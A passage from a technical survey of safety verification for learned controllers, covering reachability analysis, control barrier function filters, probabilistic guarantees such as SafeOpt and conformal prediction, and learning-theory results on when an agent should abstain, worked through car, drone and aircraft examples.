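Both methods so far propose a shape and test it. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead calculates the safe set directly. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, define it with a margin l(x), which is positive as long as the state breaks no rule. For the car, l is the distance to the wall. The value W of a state is the smallest margin that will ever occur between now and some final time T, if the controller does its best and disturbances do their worst:

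W(x, t) = max over controls, min over disturbances, of the smallest l between t and T.

If W is positive, some controller can keep the system safe until T. If not, the worst disturbances will make the system unsafe under any controller. For the car, with no disturbances and a long enough T, W is d − v²/10, the distance to the wall minus the braking distance. At 100 m from the wall, W is 10 m at 30 m/s and −8.9 m at 33 m/s.

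A computer finds W by starting at time T, where W = l, and working backwards with the equation

min{ ∂W/∂t + H, l − W } = 0, where H = max over u, min over disturbances, of ∇W · f.

Here f gives the rate of change of the state, so ∇W · f is the rate at which W changes as the system moves. The equation means that when both sides play their best, either W stays constant or the present margin is already the smallest one. The car's formula satisfies this equation. If the car brakes at a, then d − v²/10 changes at the rate −v + va/5, which is zero at the best available braking, a = 5.

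The calculation gives both the safe set for the best possible controller and the controller itself, which always picks the input that raises W most. But the computer has to store W on a grid, which grows exponentially with the number of variables, as the finite models for shields do. A drone that moves only in a vertical plane has six variables (two positions, a tilt and their rates of change). With 100 points for each variable, the grid has 10¹² cells and takes up eight terabytes at eight bytes per cell. A drone that moves in three dimensions has twelve variables and would need 10²⁴ cells.

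The number of coefficients in a polynomial grows much more slowly as variables are added. A degree-four polynomial has 210 coefficients in six variables and 1,820 in twelve. But a single polynomial has to match the entire boundary of the safe set, and wherever it can't, the certified region leaves out some safe states.

### Changing the command as little as possible

A barrier certificate belongs to one fixed controller. A control barrier function drops that restriction and asks only that in every state with h ≥ 0, some permitted input u gives h′ ≥ −α(h), where α plays the part of σ. The safeguard can then solve a small optimisation problem at every step:

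minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to h′(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

This filter makes the smallest safe change to a command. For most machines of interest, h′ changes linearly with u, so finding that change is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly and reliably.

For the car, take h = d − v²/10 and α(h) = kh. Since h′ = −v + va/5, the condition becomes

a ≥ 5(1 − kh/v).

Suppose the driver coasts towards the wall at 30 m/s and k is 1 per second. The filter does nothing until the car is 120 m away, where h = 30, and then starts to brake gently. A car still doing 30 m/s at 100 m would have to brake at 3.3 m/s², and the required braking approaches 5 m/s² as h approaches zero. With k = 4, the filter starts at 97.5 m and brakes more abruptly. With either value of k, the problem has a solution whenever h ≥ 0, because full braking makes h′ zero, which satisfies the condition.

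The function h has to describe the safe set, not just the constraint set. If h were the distance d, then h′ = −v, which does not contain the braking input, so the filter could not influence whether its condition was met. Finding a suitable h is as hard as before, and Hobbs and colleagues call this the key challenge of the method.

The alternative is to define h through a simulated fallback, which makes it a backup control barrier function. The filter then keeps the system in states from which the fallback would bring it to a small backup set within a fixed time. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out that the size of the resulting region depends on which fallback the engineers chose. Much work this year tries to reduce that dependence. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) aims to find a larger backup set together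 with a controller for it, while *SafeSpace* (2026) combines safe sets from backup barrier functions.

### A failed proof does not mean danger

A state that a verifier cannot certify may still be safe. Verifiers usually follow a set of possible states forward in time and enclose it in a simple shape, such as a box, at each step. The box includes some states that the system cannot reach, and this excess accumulates. If the box touches an unsafe state, the system itself may never reach one. No amount of computing power removes this problem completely, because exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, which means that no program can give the right answer in every case.

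In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* by Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), a learned controller for a simulated car did nothing unsafe in 1,000 sampled runs, but the verifier found a possible violation after three time steps. Kresse and colleagues say the flagged regions could reflect rare behaviour that sampling missed, or could result from enclosing boxes that are too large.

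One response is to certify more states while the machine is running. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (Uzun and Daş, 2026) simulates a drone that must descend from 11 m to height zero through a narrow slot. Its fallback is to climb to 12 m and hover, and the filter looks 5 seconds ahead. An ordinary filter stops the drone at 8.64 m because the fallback would take more than 5 seconds from any lower height, even though it would still save the drone.

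Uzun and Daş's filter stores and reuses its proofs. It covers part of a predicted climb with a chain of overlapping balls in the state space and checks that the fallback carries every state in one ball into the next. The last ball must lie inside the original backup set or a ball from an earlier chain. Later predictions only have to reach a stored ball within 5 seconds, because the rest of the path is already certified. Three such extensions lowered the limit for a drone at rest from 8.64 m to 5.33 m, then 2.36 m, and finally −0.49 m, which let the drone reach its goal.

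The ordinary filter could also reach the goal if it predicted 10 seconds ahead, but each prediction then took 2.5 milliseconds instead of 1.2. Storing 6,229 balls added at most 0.5 milliseconds per step. The proof assumes an exact model without disturbances. Uzun and Daş also assume, without proof, that the fallback keeps the drone in the original backup set.

Maderbacher and colleagues, whose method also extends the region during operation, tested how far to extend it at a time. They ran a simulated racing car for 7.5 laps, starting with no certified region. Whenever the primary controller proposed a new state, the program tried to certify that state plus a margin around it. With a margin of 0.25, it made 2,945 extensions and the fallback took control 123 times. With a margin of 1.0, it needed only 803 extensions, but more attempts failed and the fallback took control 268 times. Each extension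 took less than a second on a desktop computer. Patching the fallback as well took 4 hours for ten laps of one track and 18 hours for another, so they recommend doing that in a simulator beforehand.

Kresse and colleagues change the primary controller instead. Their method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the states into finitely many cells and use one action per cell. Blocking the last action before a crash is often useless, because the action that sends a car into a wall happens several seconds earlier. So when the verifier finds a possible violation, ReachECO looks for another action at that step. If none works, it goes back one step and tries again, requiring safety for one step longer. Once it has a fix for every violation, a solver looks for a single set of actions that satisfies all the fixes and stays close to the original controller. If the fixes conflict, ReachECO goes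 further back and looks for earlier changes. It returns "unknown" only if it has gone back to the first time step and still finds no repair.

The method repaired all five of the learned cruise controllers that Kresse and colleagues trained, and certified them as safe for unlimited time. Even when it wasn't given the states that were beyond rescue, it took 19 seconds on average and changed about 13 per cent of the cells. The controllers' average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. Retraining with a penalty for unsafe behaviour changed about 41 per cent of the cells and never produced a controller that was safe in every test run. For the simulated car that had passed 1,000 runs, ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed verification. Some of those changes may have been unnecessary, but that seems acceptable in exchange for a proof. The tests involved only systems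 with few variables, though, and Kresse and colleagues call scaling up the most important remaining challenge.

### Errors in the model

All the regions so far assume that the equations are exact. Suppose a draught pushes the weight on the spring with an unknown but bounded force w, so that x₂′ = −x₁ − x₂ + w. A region is robustly invariant if the system, once inside, stays there however w varies within its bounds.

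The ellipse and the circle now change places. For the ellipse,

V′ = −0.2x₁² − 2x₂² + (0.2x₁ + 2.2x₂)w.

Along the edge of the smaller region, the rate of change stays negative as long as the push w is no larger than about 0.37 in either direction. For the larger region, the circle, the rate of change is −2x₂² + 2x₂w, which is positive whenever x₂ lies between 0 and w, so even the slightest push can carry the weight out. A designer who picks whichever certificate covers the most states may therefore end up with one that fails under a slight disturbance.

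The optimisation filter can also allow for disturbances by requiring its condition to hold for every possible w. h′ usually depends linearly on w, so if the possible disturbances form a shape with flat sides, such as a box, the filter only needs to check the corners rather than infinitely many values of w.

### Errors in measurement

Wrong measurements are harder to deal with, because the controller bases its decision on them. Lin and colleagues handle them by fixing the controller first. They treat the measurement error as an opponent, who may shift the estimated state by any amount up to a bound, and then compute W for the combined system. If the controller is too complicated to analyse exactly, they use bounds on its possible outputs, which can only make the answer more cautious. One of their cases is an aircraft that taxis along a centreline at 5 m/s, with a neural network estimating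 its position from a camera on the wing. Lin and colleagues note that one can always choose a bound large enough to contain every error that occurs. In practice somebody has to know that bound, and a network may make much larger errors on images unlike its training data. (Bounds that hold only with a stated probability need different proofs.)

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, designed a filter that does not need to know the bound. They observe that a wrong estimate affects the machine as a wrong command, and they add a safety term to the barrier condition:

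h′ ≥ −α(h) + γ₁b + γ₂b²,

where b measures how strongly the input affects h. If the error in the command is at most γ₁, the system stays in the original region. If the error is larger, say e, the system may leave, but only by a limited amount. With α(h) = h, the value of h stays above −(e − γ₁)²/(4γ₂). For γ₁ = γ₂ = 1 and an error of 2, that is −0.25.

This is a graceful way to fail, but the filter is guaranteed to exist only if the input is unlimited. The car at the edge of its safe set already needs its full 5 m/s² of braking, so the extra term would require more than the brakes can deliver.

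Another approach is to accept only inputs that satisfy the barrier condition for every state consistent with the estimate. This sounds as cautious as a controller can be. But Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2026), in *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty*, found that such a controller can steer itself to a place where no input qualifies. (CBF stands for control barrier function.)

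Their example happens to be the same weight on a spring, now with a push u from the controller, so that x₂′ = −x₁ − x₂ + u. The rule is that the state must stay out of an ellipse around the rest state, with h = x₁² + x₂² − ½x₁x₂ − 1. With α(h) = h, the barrier condition is

1.5(x₁² − x₂²) − 1 + (2x₂ − ½x₁)u ≥ 0.

The sign of 2x₂ − ½x₁ determines whether a push to the right helps or harms. Each measurement may be wrong by up to 0.5. If the estimate is (1, 0.3), the true state could be (0.9, 0.8), which requires a push of at least 0.65, or (0.95, −0.2), which requires a push of at most 0.34, so no push satisfies both requirements.

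In simulations, the controller always used the smallest push that was safe for every consistent state. From several starting points, it still ended up in the region where no such push exists, because it checked only that the present push was safe, not that there would be a safe one later.

The proposed remedy is a second barrier that keeps 2x₂ − ½x₁ at or above a small positive number such as 0.1. On that side of the line, a push to the right always helps, so a large enough push is safe for every consistent state. A mirror-image barrier covers systems that start on the other side. In simulations with this second barrier and random errors of up to 0.5, the weight avoided both the forbidden ellipse and the region without safe inputs. The construction also works for some systems that need more than two barriers, including many whose h is a polynomial.

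But the proof allows pushes of any size, and this example requires arbitrarily large ones. Staying on that side of the line means x₁′ = x₂ ≥ x₁/4 + 0.05, so a weight that starts at (1, 1) must keep moving away from its rest position, at least doubling its distance every 2.8 seconds. The spring pulls back harder as the distance grows, so the force needed would eventually exceed what any real motor can supply.

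Abstaining does not help once the system has reached the region without safe inputs, because withholding the push is the same as choosing u = 0. For example, if the estimate is (1, 0.3) but the true state is (0.9, 0.8), h is only 0.09, and with no push it falls to zero in about a tenth of a second.

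## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

To use the formula for braking distance, engineers must know how hard the car brakes. If they estimate this from trial stops on dry and damp roads, no number of trials can prove that the car always brakes at 5 m/s², because the trials may have gone better than usual by chance and the next road may be wetter than any of them. The same problem arises when a neural network estimates the car's position from camera images. At best, engineers can then prove that the car stays safe with probability 1 − α, where α is a risk they choose in advance, such as 0.05. (This α is a number, unlike the function α(h) in the barrier condition.) Even that proof needs assumptions about how the data relate to the situations the car will meet.

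### Acting on the pessimistic edge of a band

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a band of values for each input x, described by a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). The standard deviation is small near the measured points and grows with distance from them.

Suppose the model predicts a car's braking deceleration from the depth of water on the road. At a depth close to those tested in several trials, it might predict 5 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.2. At a depth far from any tested, it might predict 4.6 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.8. A monitor that uses the lower edge of the band, two standard deviations below the mean, assumes 4.6 m/s² in the first case and 3 m/s² in the second. At 30 m/s, it therefore starts braking 98 m from the wall in the first case and 150 m from it in the second. If the model is right, the actual deceleration is below the lower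 edge about 2.3 per cent of the time.

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, used such bands to search for the best setting of a system without trying dangerous ones. Their method, SafeOpt, starts from a few settings that engineers know to be safe and a threshold below which performance must not fall. It then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the lower edge l(x) and the upper edge u(x) of the band from all measurements so far.
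2. Count a setting x as safe if some setting z, already known to be safe, satisfies l(z) − L·|x − z| ≥ threshold. L is the steepest rate at which performance can change.
3. Among the safe settings, find those that might be the best (their upper edge is above the highest lower edge) and those that might reveal more safe settings.
4. Try whichever of these has the widest band.

Suppose a drone's performance score must stay above 0 and changes by at most 4 per unit of some gain in its controller. At a gain of 2, the lower edge of the score's confidence band is 3, so every gain within 0.75 of it is safe. The drone flies with a gain of 2.75, and the result raises the lower edge there to 2. Gains up to 3.25 are now safe. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied a modified SafeOpt to drones. To find trials that could enlarge the safe set, the algorithm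 adds an imaginary measurement at the upper edge and checks whether the set would grow. The widest bands are usually at the boundary of the safe set, so the search tends to move outwards.

*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the method to several safety rules at once. It also proves that the safe set will grow within a finite number of trials if it can grow at all. But the search never reaches the best setting if it lies beyond a wide stretch of unsafe ones. Engineers still use the method; *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) applies it to network settings that affect signal quality.

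The guarantee depends on a single event, that the band contains the true function at every setting and after every trial. If that event has probability 0.95, the whole search is safe with probability at least 0.95, however many trials it takes.

The weak point is the width of the band, because the proof needs an upper limit on the function's "RKHS norm", which roughly measures how irregular the function is. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), engineers cannot at present derive such a limit from what they usually know about a machine. In numerical experiments, a wrong limit led to significant safety violations. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm from data and proves safety for the resulting algorithm. Another approach assumes limits on the measurement noise and on L instead,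 but L is about as hard to estimate as the norm. I think all of these guarantees involve some guesswork, and an engineer who picks the limit by feel has no proof of safety.

### A shield with a learned model

SafeOpt chooses settings between trials, whereas *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) uses the same kind of band to decide at every time step whether a learning controller may act. The equations of motion are unknown, so the method fits one Gaussian process per state variable to predict how that variable changes from one step to the next. The designer must still supply a simple fallback controller and its backup set.

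A state is recoverable if, after one step by the primary controller, the fallback reaches the backup set within N steps without breaking a rule. Bastani's shield uses much the same test. A state is ε-recoverable if the fallback succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε, given random disturbances and sensor noise. The monitor lets the primary controller act only in states that are ε-recoverable, where ε is the risk allotted to that step.

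The theorem assumes that the system starts in the backup set and the backup set lies inside the constraint set. If the risks allotted to the steps add up to ε, the system satisfies the constraints for the whole run with probability at least 1 − ε. The proof is the induction from the switching argument, except that the fallback may now fail with a small probability at each step. By the union bound, the probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the probabilities of failure at each step. At a risk of 10⁻⁴ per step, the guaranteed probability is 98 per cent for 200 steps and 90 per cent for 1,000.

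To check a state, the monitor predicts a cloud of possible next states, feeds that cloud into the next prediction, and so on. It approximates each cloud by a bell curve with the same mean and spread and draws an ellipsoid around it. Every ellipsoid must fit inside the constraint set, and the last one must also fit inside the backup set. Checking by random simulation instead would take about 46,000 samples per check to certify a risk of 10⁻⁴ with 99 per cent confidence. In a timing test on a cart balancing a pole, with a horizon of 20 steps, the ellipsoid method took 1.7 seconds, while simulating only 5,000 samples took 36 seconds.

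A second theorem connects the ellipsoids to the true risk. It assumes that the learned model is well calibrated, which holds only with probability 1 − δ, and that the clouds differ negligibly from bell curves. Goodall tested each cloud's shape with 5,000 samples. Most clouds passed in the cart-and-pole task, but every cloud from the twelfth step onwards failed in the obstacle-avoidance tasks. The ellipsoids also look too small for systems with several variables, because the monitor sets their size with the rule for a single variable, about 3.7 standard deviations at a risk of 10⁻⁴. In four dimensions, an ellipsoid of that size contains 99.2 per cent of the probability instead of 99.99, so the stated bounds seem too optimistic.

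Despite these doubts, the shielded controller had a measured safety probability of 1.000 at the end of training in all ten simulated tasks, averaged over five runs. In seven tasks, it also earned or tied for the highest reward among the perfectly safe methods. Two of the other methods, Bastani's shield and a later extension, had the exact equations of motion and faced no noise. Earlier in training, however, the shield let some violations through because the model had too little data to be well calibrated. The proof does not cover that period, when a learning controller is probably most erratic.

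Safety sometimes lowered the score. When the cart had to move as well as balance its pole, the shielded controller scored 31 points. A method that only penalised violations during training scored 171, but was safe in only 81 per cent of runs. In the hardest task, a one-legged hopping robot with 11 measured variables, the backup set was so small that the shield overrode the learned primary controller at every step. The robot stayed upright for all 1,000 steps and received the full 1,000 points for doing so.

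### A threshold from ranked errors

Conformal prediction sets an error margin without assuming that errors follow a bell curve or that there is a limit on steepness. It needs only a list of past errors and an assumption about their order.

Suppose engineers record 99 drives towards a wall and score each drive by the largest amount by which the sensor overstated the distance at any time. They want a margin that the next drive's score will exceed with probability at most α = 0.05.

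1. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
2. Assume that the 100 scores, including the unknown new one, are exchangeable, so that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely.
3. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, if there are no ties. It has a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 95.
4. If it is among the lowest 95, at most 94 of the recorded scores lie below it, so it cannot exceed the 95th smallest recorded score.

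The margin is therefore the 95th smallest score. If that is 1.8 m, the monitor subtracts 1.8 m from every distance reading. For n scores, the rule is to take the one with rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. If k is larger than n, no finite margin is large enough. A 5 per cent risk needs at least 19 scores and a 0.1 per cent risk needs at least 999. The scores can come from any model, however bad, since a bad one just leads to a wide margin. (The same argument can certify software agents, or set a deadline for starting a recovery.)

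At a risk of 5 per cent per drive, the guarantee is expected to fail in about 50 of 1,000 drives, meaning that the sensor is wrong by more than 1.8 m at some point in the drive. Many of these drives will end without a crash, for instance because the error happens far from the wall. The 5 per cent is an average over possible calibration sets. If the drives are independent, the long-run failure rate for one set of 99 scores will typically be between 3 and 7 per cent.

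The guarantee also averages over conditions, so it can hold overall while the risk in some conditions is much higher. If nine drives in ten are dry, and the safety margin is false on 1 per cent of dry drives and 41 per cent of wet ones, the overall rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 41 = 5 per cent, as promised. Engineers can calibrate wet drives separately if they have at least 19 of them. They cannot do this for every state, because a car hardly ever visits the same state twice.

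Exchangeability is easy to break. If the engineers recorded all their drives in summer, a drive in January is not exchangeable with them. Successive readings within one drive are not exchangeable either, because an error at one moment makes a similar error a tenth of a second later more likely. Using one score per drive avoids this second problem, because whole drives, unlike readings, may well come in an arbitrary order.

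### An aircraft that stops when its camera fails

A margin helps little if the sensor can fail completely. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* deals with a camera whose neural network works well in familiar weather but may be wrong by any amount in other conditions. The design combines a tolerated error, an escape plan that does not use the camera, and an alarm.

The designer chooses the tolerated error. A larger limit makes the controller more cautious in normal operation, while a smaller one makes it abandon the task more often. At each step the controller plans two command sequences that share the same first command. One pursues the task, and the other must bring the machine to a recovery set, a region where it can stay safe without the camera, using only sensors that still work. This escape plan must succeed for every disturbance in a known range and every camera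 error within the tolerated limit. If the alarm sounds at the next step, the machine carries out the rest of the escape plan, much as in Black-Box Simplex.

Two drone simulations, both with a perfect alarm, show why a controller needs an escape plan before a failure occurs. In one, a drone lost its vision while landing. It broke off and climbed away, whereas a drone whose controller had no escape plan crashed. In the other, a drone had to cross a busy road on which it must not land. It kept a landing spot available on the near side, slowed down, and crossed once it had found a plan that reached the far side. A drone whose controller looked for an escape only after its vision failed came down on the road.

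Real alarms are imperfect. The researchers used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs images poorly when they are unlike its training data, so the reconstruction error serves as an anomaly score. A high score is not guaranteed to coincide with a wrong position estimate, and the conformal argument addresses this problem.

The alarm only has to sound by the moment the camera's error first exceeds the tolerated limit. Until then the escape plan is valid, and an earlier alarm does not reduce safety. So for each recorded run with a fault, the researchers keep only the anomaly score at the first fault. With 99 such scores and a 5 per cent risk, the alarm should sound whenever the current score exceeds the 5th smallest. The next fault's score has a 5 in 100 chance of being among the lowest five of all 100, in which case the alarm may not sound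 in time.

The theorem for the whole system, with m recorded faults and a chosen risk δ, is

P(no constraint broken) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(m + 1) − TV.

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of first faults in the calibration runs and in use. It is the largest difference in the probability of any event under the two distributions. If conditions change so much that TV is 0.2, the guarantee drops by 20 percentage points. Nobody can put a tight limit on TV without further assumptions, but engineers can make it zero by collecting the calibration runs with the same controller and mix of conditions as in use, and using true position data to trigger the fallback at the first fault. With 99 faults and δ = 0.05, the guarantee is then 94 per cent.

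In the main test, a simulated aircraft taxied along a runway at about 5 m/s and had to stay within 6 m of the centreline. The researchers trained its camera network on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings. They treated errors of up to 1.3 m in position and 7 degrees in heading as acceptable. The unprotected aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs in which rain began after 20 seconds. The fallback was to brake to a standstill, which needs no camera.

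In the full test, each run had a one in three chance of darkness, blur, image noise, rain or snow, which began after 13 to 19 seconds and grew worse over the next five. The researchers calibrated the alarm on 100 runs and tested it on 900. The rate of missed detections stayed below the theoretical limit at every setting tested. False alarms, meaning stops in runs without a camera fault, were close to zero at risks as low as 5 per cent. With the guarantee set at 90 per cent, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80 per cent of the aircraft that stopped would otherwise have left it.

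These are good results for so little data, though the test runs had the same mix of weather as the calibration runs, which is the case the theorem covers best. The calibration depends on the number of faults rather than the number of runs. About 33 of the 100 runs had bad weather, so the lowest risk the alarm could have certified was roughly 3 per cent. To certify a risk of one missed fault in a billion by this method, engineers would need to record about a billion faults. Once the aircraft has stopped, it stays stopped, because the proof does not allow a return to normal operation.

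### Noise without a limit

Most of the proofs so far assume that disturbances stay within some range. But gusts of wind have no obvious maximum, and the usual bell-curve model of noise gives a gust of any strength some probability. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* that no controller can then keep a system safe forever. If each step carries at least a small chance p of a gust strong enough to push the system out of its safe region, the chance of staying safe for H steps is at most (1 − p)^H, which shrinks to zero as H grows.

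They therefore guarantee safety only for a fixed number of steps. As before, h is a function that is zero or more in the safe region. At each step the controller must choose an input for which

P(h at the next step ≥ c × h now) ≥ 1 − δ,

where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If h is not negative now, meeting the inequality keeps it from becoming negative at the next step. The system then stays safe for H steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^H. A risk of 10 per cent per step sounds moderate, but 0.9²⁰ is about 0.12, so after 20 steps the guarantee is only 12 per cent.

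To limit the risk over the whole run to ε, the risk per step must be no more than 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/H), which is roughly ε/H. The table applies this to a total risk of 5 per cent and ten steps a second. The last two columns show how far the expected value of h at the next step must be above c times the current h, in standard deviations of the noise in h. One column is for noise that follows a bell curve. The other uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for noise of any shape as long as its mean and variance are known.

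| Length of run | Steps | Largest risk per step | Margin, bell curve | Margin, any shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| 2 s | 20 | 0.0026 | 2.8 | 20 |
| 1 minute | 600 | 0.000085 | 3.8 | 108 |
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 0.0000014 | 4.7 | 838 |

If the noise follows a bell curve, a run 36,000 times as long needs a margin only about three times as wide. But this relies on the curve accurately describing events that happen about once in 700,000 steps, and a few thousand measurements are too few to check that. Without the bell curve assumption, an hour-long run needs a margin of 838 standard deviations, which few machines could provide.

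The recovery-based shield has the same difficulty. At ten steps a second, its risk of 10⁻⁴ per step adds up to more than 1 within 17 minutes, after which the union bound provides no guarantee. Goodall suggests shrinking the permitted risk over time in proportion to 1/(t + 1)², which keeps the total finite even for an endless run. This is consistent with the result on unlimited noise, because the shield assumes limited disturbances and a backup set that the system never leaves under the fallback. But with a total risk of 5 per cent, the permitted risk for the next step after an hour would be only about 4 × 10⁻¹². The ellipsoids would then have to reach 6.8 standard deviations, and any error in their shape would matter far more.

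Engineers can also work from recorded disturbances. Mestres and colleagues give one method that adds a safety margin to the average of the samples and another that requires the chosen input to work for every sample. Both guarantees are probabilistic because the samples may be unrepresentative and the next disturbance may be unusual. In their simulation, a four-legged robot walked for 20 steps in a corridor one metre wide. With a 10 per cent risk per step, up to 88 per cent of runs could fail in theory, but far fewer did. The first method needed 3,252 samples and the second needed 113 to reach 99 per cent confidence at a single step, or 80 per cent over all 20.

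The cautious methods also stopped working at lower noise levels. The method that averages samples found no acceptable input once the noise reached a standard deviation of 0.13 m, while the method that checks every sample failed at 0.21 m.

A real robot then had to cross a slippery, sideways-sloping ramp. It regularly slid out of bounds both without a filter and with a filter that ignored the disturbances. With the averaging method and 5,000 recorded steps, it succeeded in four of five runs. This is a clear improvement, but five runs are too few to test a stated probability, because a true success rate of 50 per cent or 95 per cent could easily produce the same result.

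## What learning theory proves about when to abstain

The methods described so far start from something engineers already know to be safe, such as a backup set or a few tested settings. Learning theorists study an agent that must find out for itself where it can act. Their theorems give upper bounds on how often it must abstain while it learns, and identify some cases in which no amount of caution is enough.

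### Abstaining when the odds are known

The oldest result, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), is the best rule for a system that already knows its chance of being wrong about each input. The system should abstain whenever that chance exceeds the loss from abstaining divided by the loss from an error. If an unnecessary stop has a loss of 1 and a crash has a loss of 10,000, a car should stop whenever the chance of a crash is above 1 in 10,000. How often it stops then depends only on how often the risk exceeds that threshold.

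Chow also showed that a system's error rate can be calculated from how often it abstains at each tolerated chance of error. If lowering the tolerated chance from 2 to 1 per cent makes the system abstain on another tenth of its inputs, it would have been wrong on between 1 and 2 per cent of those, so they contributed between 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points to its error rate. Adding up such steps gives the total error rate without checking any answers. But all of this assumes that the system's estimates of its chance of error are accurate. If they are too low, it will abstain too seldom and its calculated error rate will also be too low.

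### Abstaining where the possible rules disagree

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes a learner that assumes only that the correct rule belongs to a known set of candidates. Inputs arrive one at a time, and an adversary may choose them. For each input, the learner either makes a prediction or answers "I don't know". If it answers "I don't know", it then sees the correct answer. A run fails if any prediction is inaccurate. The chance of failure must stay below a chosen level, and the learner may answer "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

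In one example, a bar has ten regulars. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain other regular is there to stop him. The learner has to predict whether each night's group will fight, without knowing who the two are. There are 90 possible pairs. The learner keeps every pair that fits what it has seen and predicts only if all of them give the same answer. Each time it abstains, it then sees what happened and can rule out at least one pair, so it abstains at most 89 times. If it instead memorised the outcome for every possible group, it might have to abstain 1,024 times.

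Noise makes the learner abstain more often. To estimate a coin's chance of heads to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, it abstains up to 738 times. Some sets of rules require far more abstentions. Suppose a state is safe only if certain conditions hold, and the learner does not know which of 40 conditions matter. A learner that may guess makes at most 41 mistakes, while one that may never be wrong can need on the order of a million "I don't know" answers. This is less of a problem for a monitor, because the guessing learner classifies a state as unsafe whenever it is in doubt. All its mistakes are therefore false alarms, though someone has to tell it afterwards that those states were safe.

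If the correct rule is not among the candidates, the limit on abstentions still holds but the predictions may be wrong. For example, in a bar with two troublemakers, all the remaining pairs might wrongly predict a peaceful night.

In selective classification, the learner gets all its examples in advance and later inputs come from the same source. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, measure such a learner by its risk, the error rate on the inputs it accepts, and its coverage, the share of inputs it accepts. Suppose engineers drive a car at a foam wall at 30 m/s, brake at randomly chosen distances of up to 200 m, and record whether it stops in time. If the longest distance that led to a crash was 89 m and the shortest that did not was 92 m, the learner abstains between the two. After 99 drives, this gap covers about 2 per cent of the distances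 on average, and doubling the number of drives roughly halves it.

El-Yaniv and Wiener prove a similar result for any finite set of candidate rules. A learner that abstains wherever the remaining candidates disagree is never wrong, and the share of inputs it rejects falls as 1/m, where m is the number of examples. No other learner that is never wrong can accept more. With infinitely many candidates, the rejected share may not fall at all. Suppose a straight line divides safe positions from unsafe ones, all positions lie on a circle, and all the examples so far were safe. For any new point on the circle, some line separates it from all the examples, so the learner can't rule out that the point is unsafe and must reject every position it has not already seen. For better-behaved data, such as a mixture of bell curves, the rejected share is again guaranteed to fall as the number of examples grows.

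If the labels are noisy, there may be no perfect candidate. Wiener and El-Yaniv, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, therefore only require the learner to match the best candidate on the inputs it accepts, and the rejected share then shrinks as a power of 1/√m instead of 1/m. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, use disagreement in the same way to choose treatments from past records. Their method finds the policies that did nearly best on half the data and allows abstaining where they disagree with the best one. Abstaining earns the value of a random guess plus a small bonus p. With n records, the regret falls as 1/(pn) instead of the usual 1/√n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two are equal for 10,000 records and a bonus of 0.01, so with that many records the faster rate helps only if the bonus is larger.

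Several papers this year study a mixture of the two settings, in which most inputs come from a fixed source but an adversary inserts others. The learner may abstain on the inserted inputs without penalty. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) proves that a learner that knows the source can limit itself to about d log T mistakes in T steps and, on average, at most two needless abstentions. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the candidate rules can label in every possible combination.

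A learner that does not know the source does much worse. For any α between 0 and 1, *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) shows that some adversary can force either about T^α mistakes or about T^(1−α) needless abstentions over T inputs. With a million inputs, keeping mistakes to around ten could therefore mean about 100,000 needless abstentions. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (2026) studies the case where no candidate rule is perfect.

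All these learners accept some mistakes by design. For instance, the learner in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) predicts only when it can certify that it would learn enough from being wrong. That policy is sensible for a spam filter, but a single mistake may destroy a car.

### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that avoids disasters nobody has defined for it. It starts with a list of possible worlds, gives each a probability, and updates these as it observes. At each step:

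1. It takes the most probable worlds until they make up a fraction β of the total, such as 95 per cent.
2. It finds the policy that earns the most in the worst of these worlds.
3. It draws one world and one model of its mentor at random from its beliefs. The mentor is a person or a policy known to be safe.
4. If that mentor would earn sufficiently more in that world than the agent's own worst case, or if the worst case is zero, the mentor acts. Otherwise the agent does.

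Let E be any event that has never happened. If the list is rich enough, it contains a twin of the true world that behaves identically until E happens and gives no reward from then on. Observations before E cannot distinguish the two, so the ratio of their probabilities stays constant until E happens. If β is high enough, the twin is always among the worlds considered in step 1, and any policy that causes E at this step has a worst case of zero. The agent will therefore choose another policy or hand over to the mentor.

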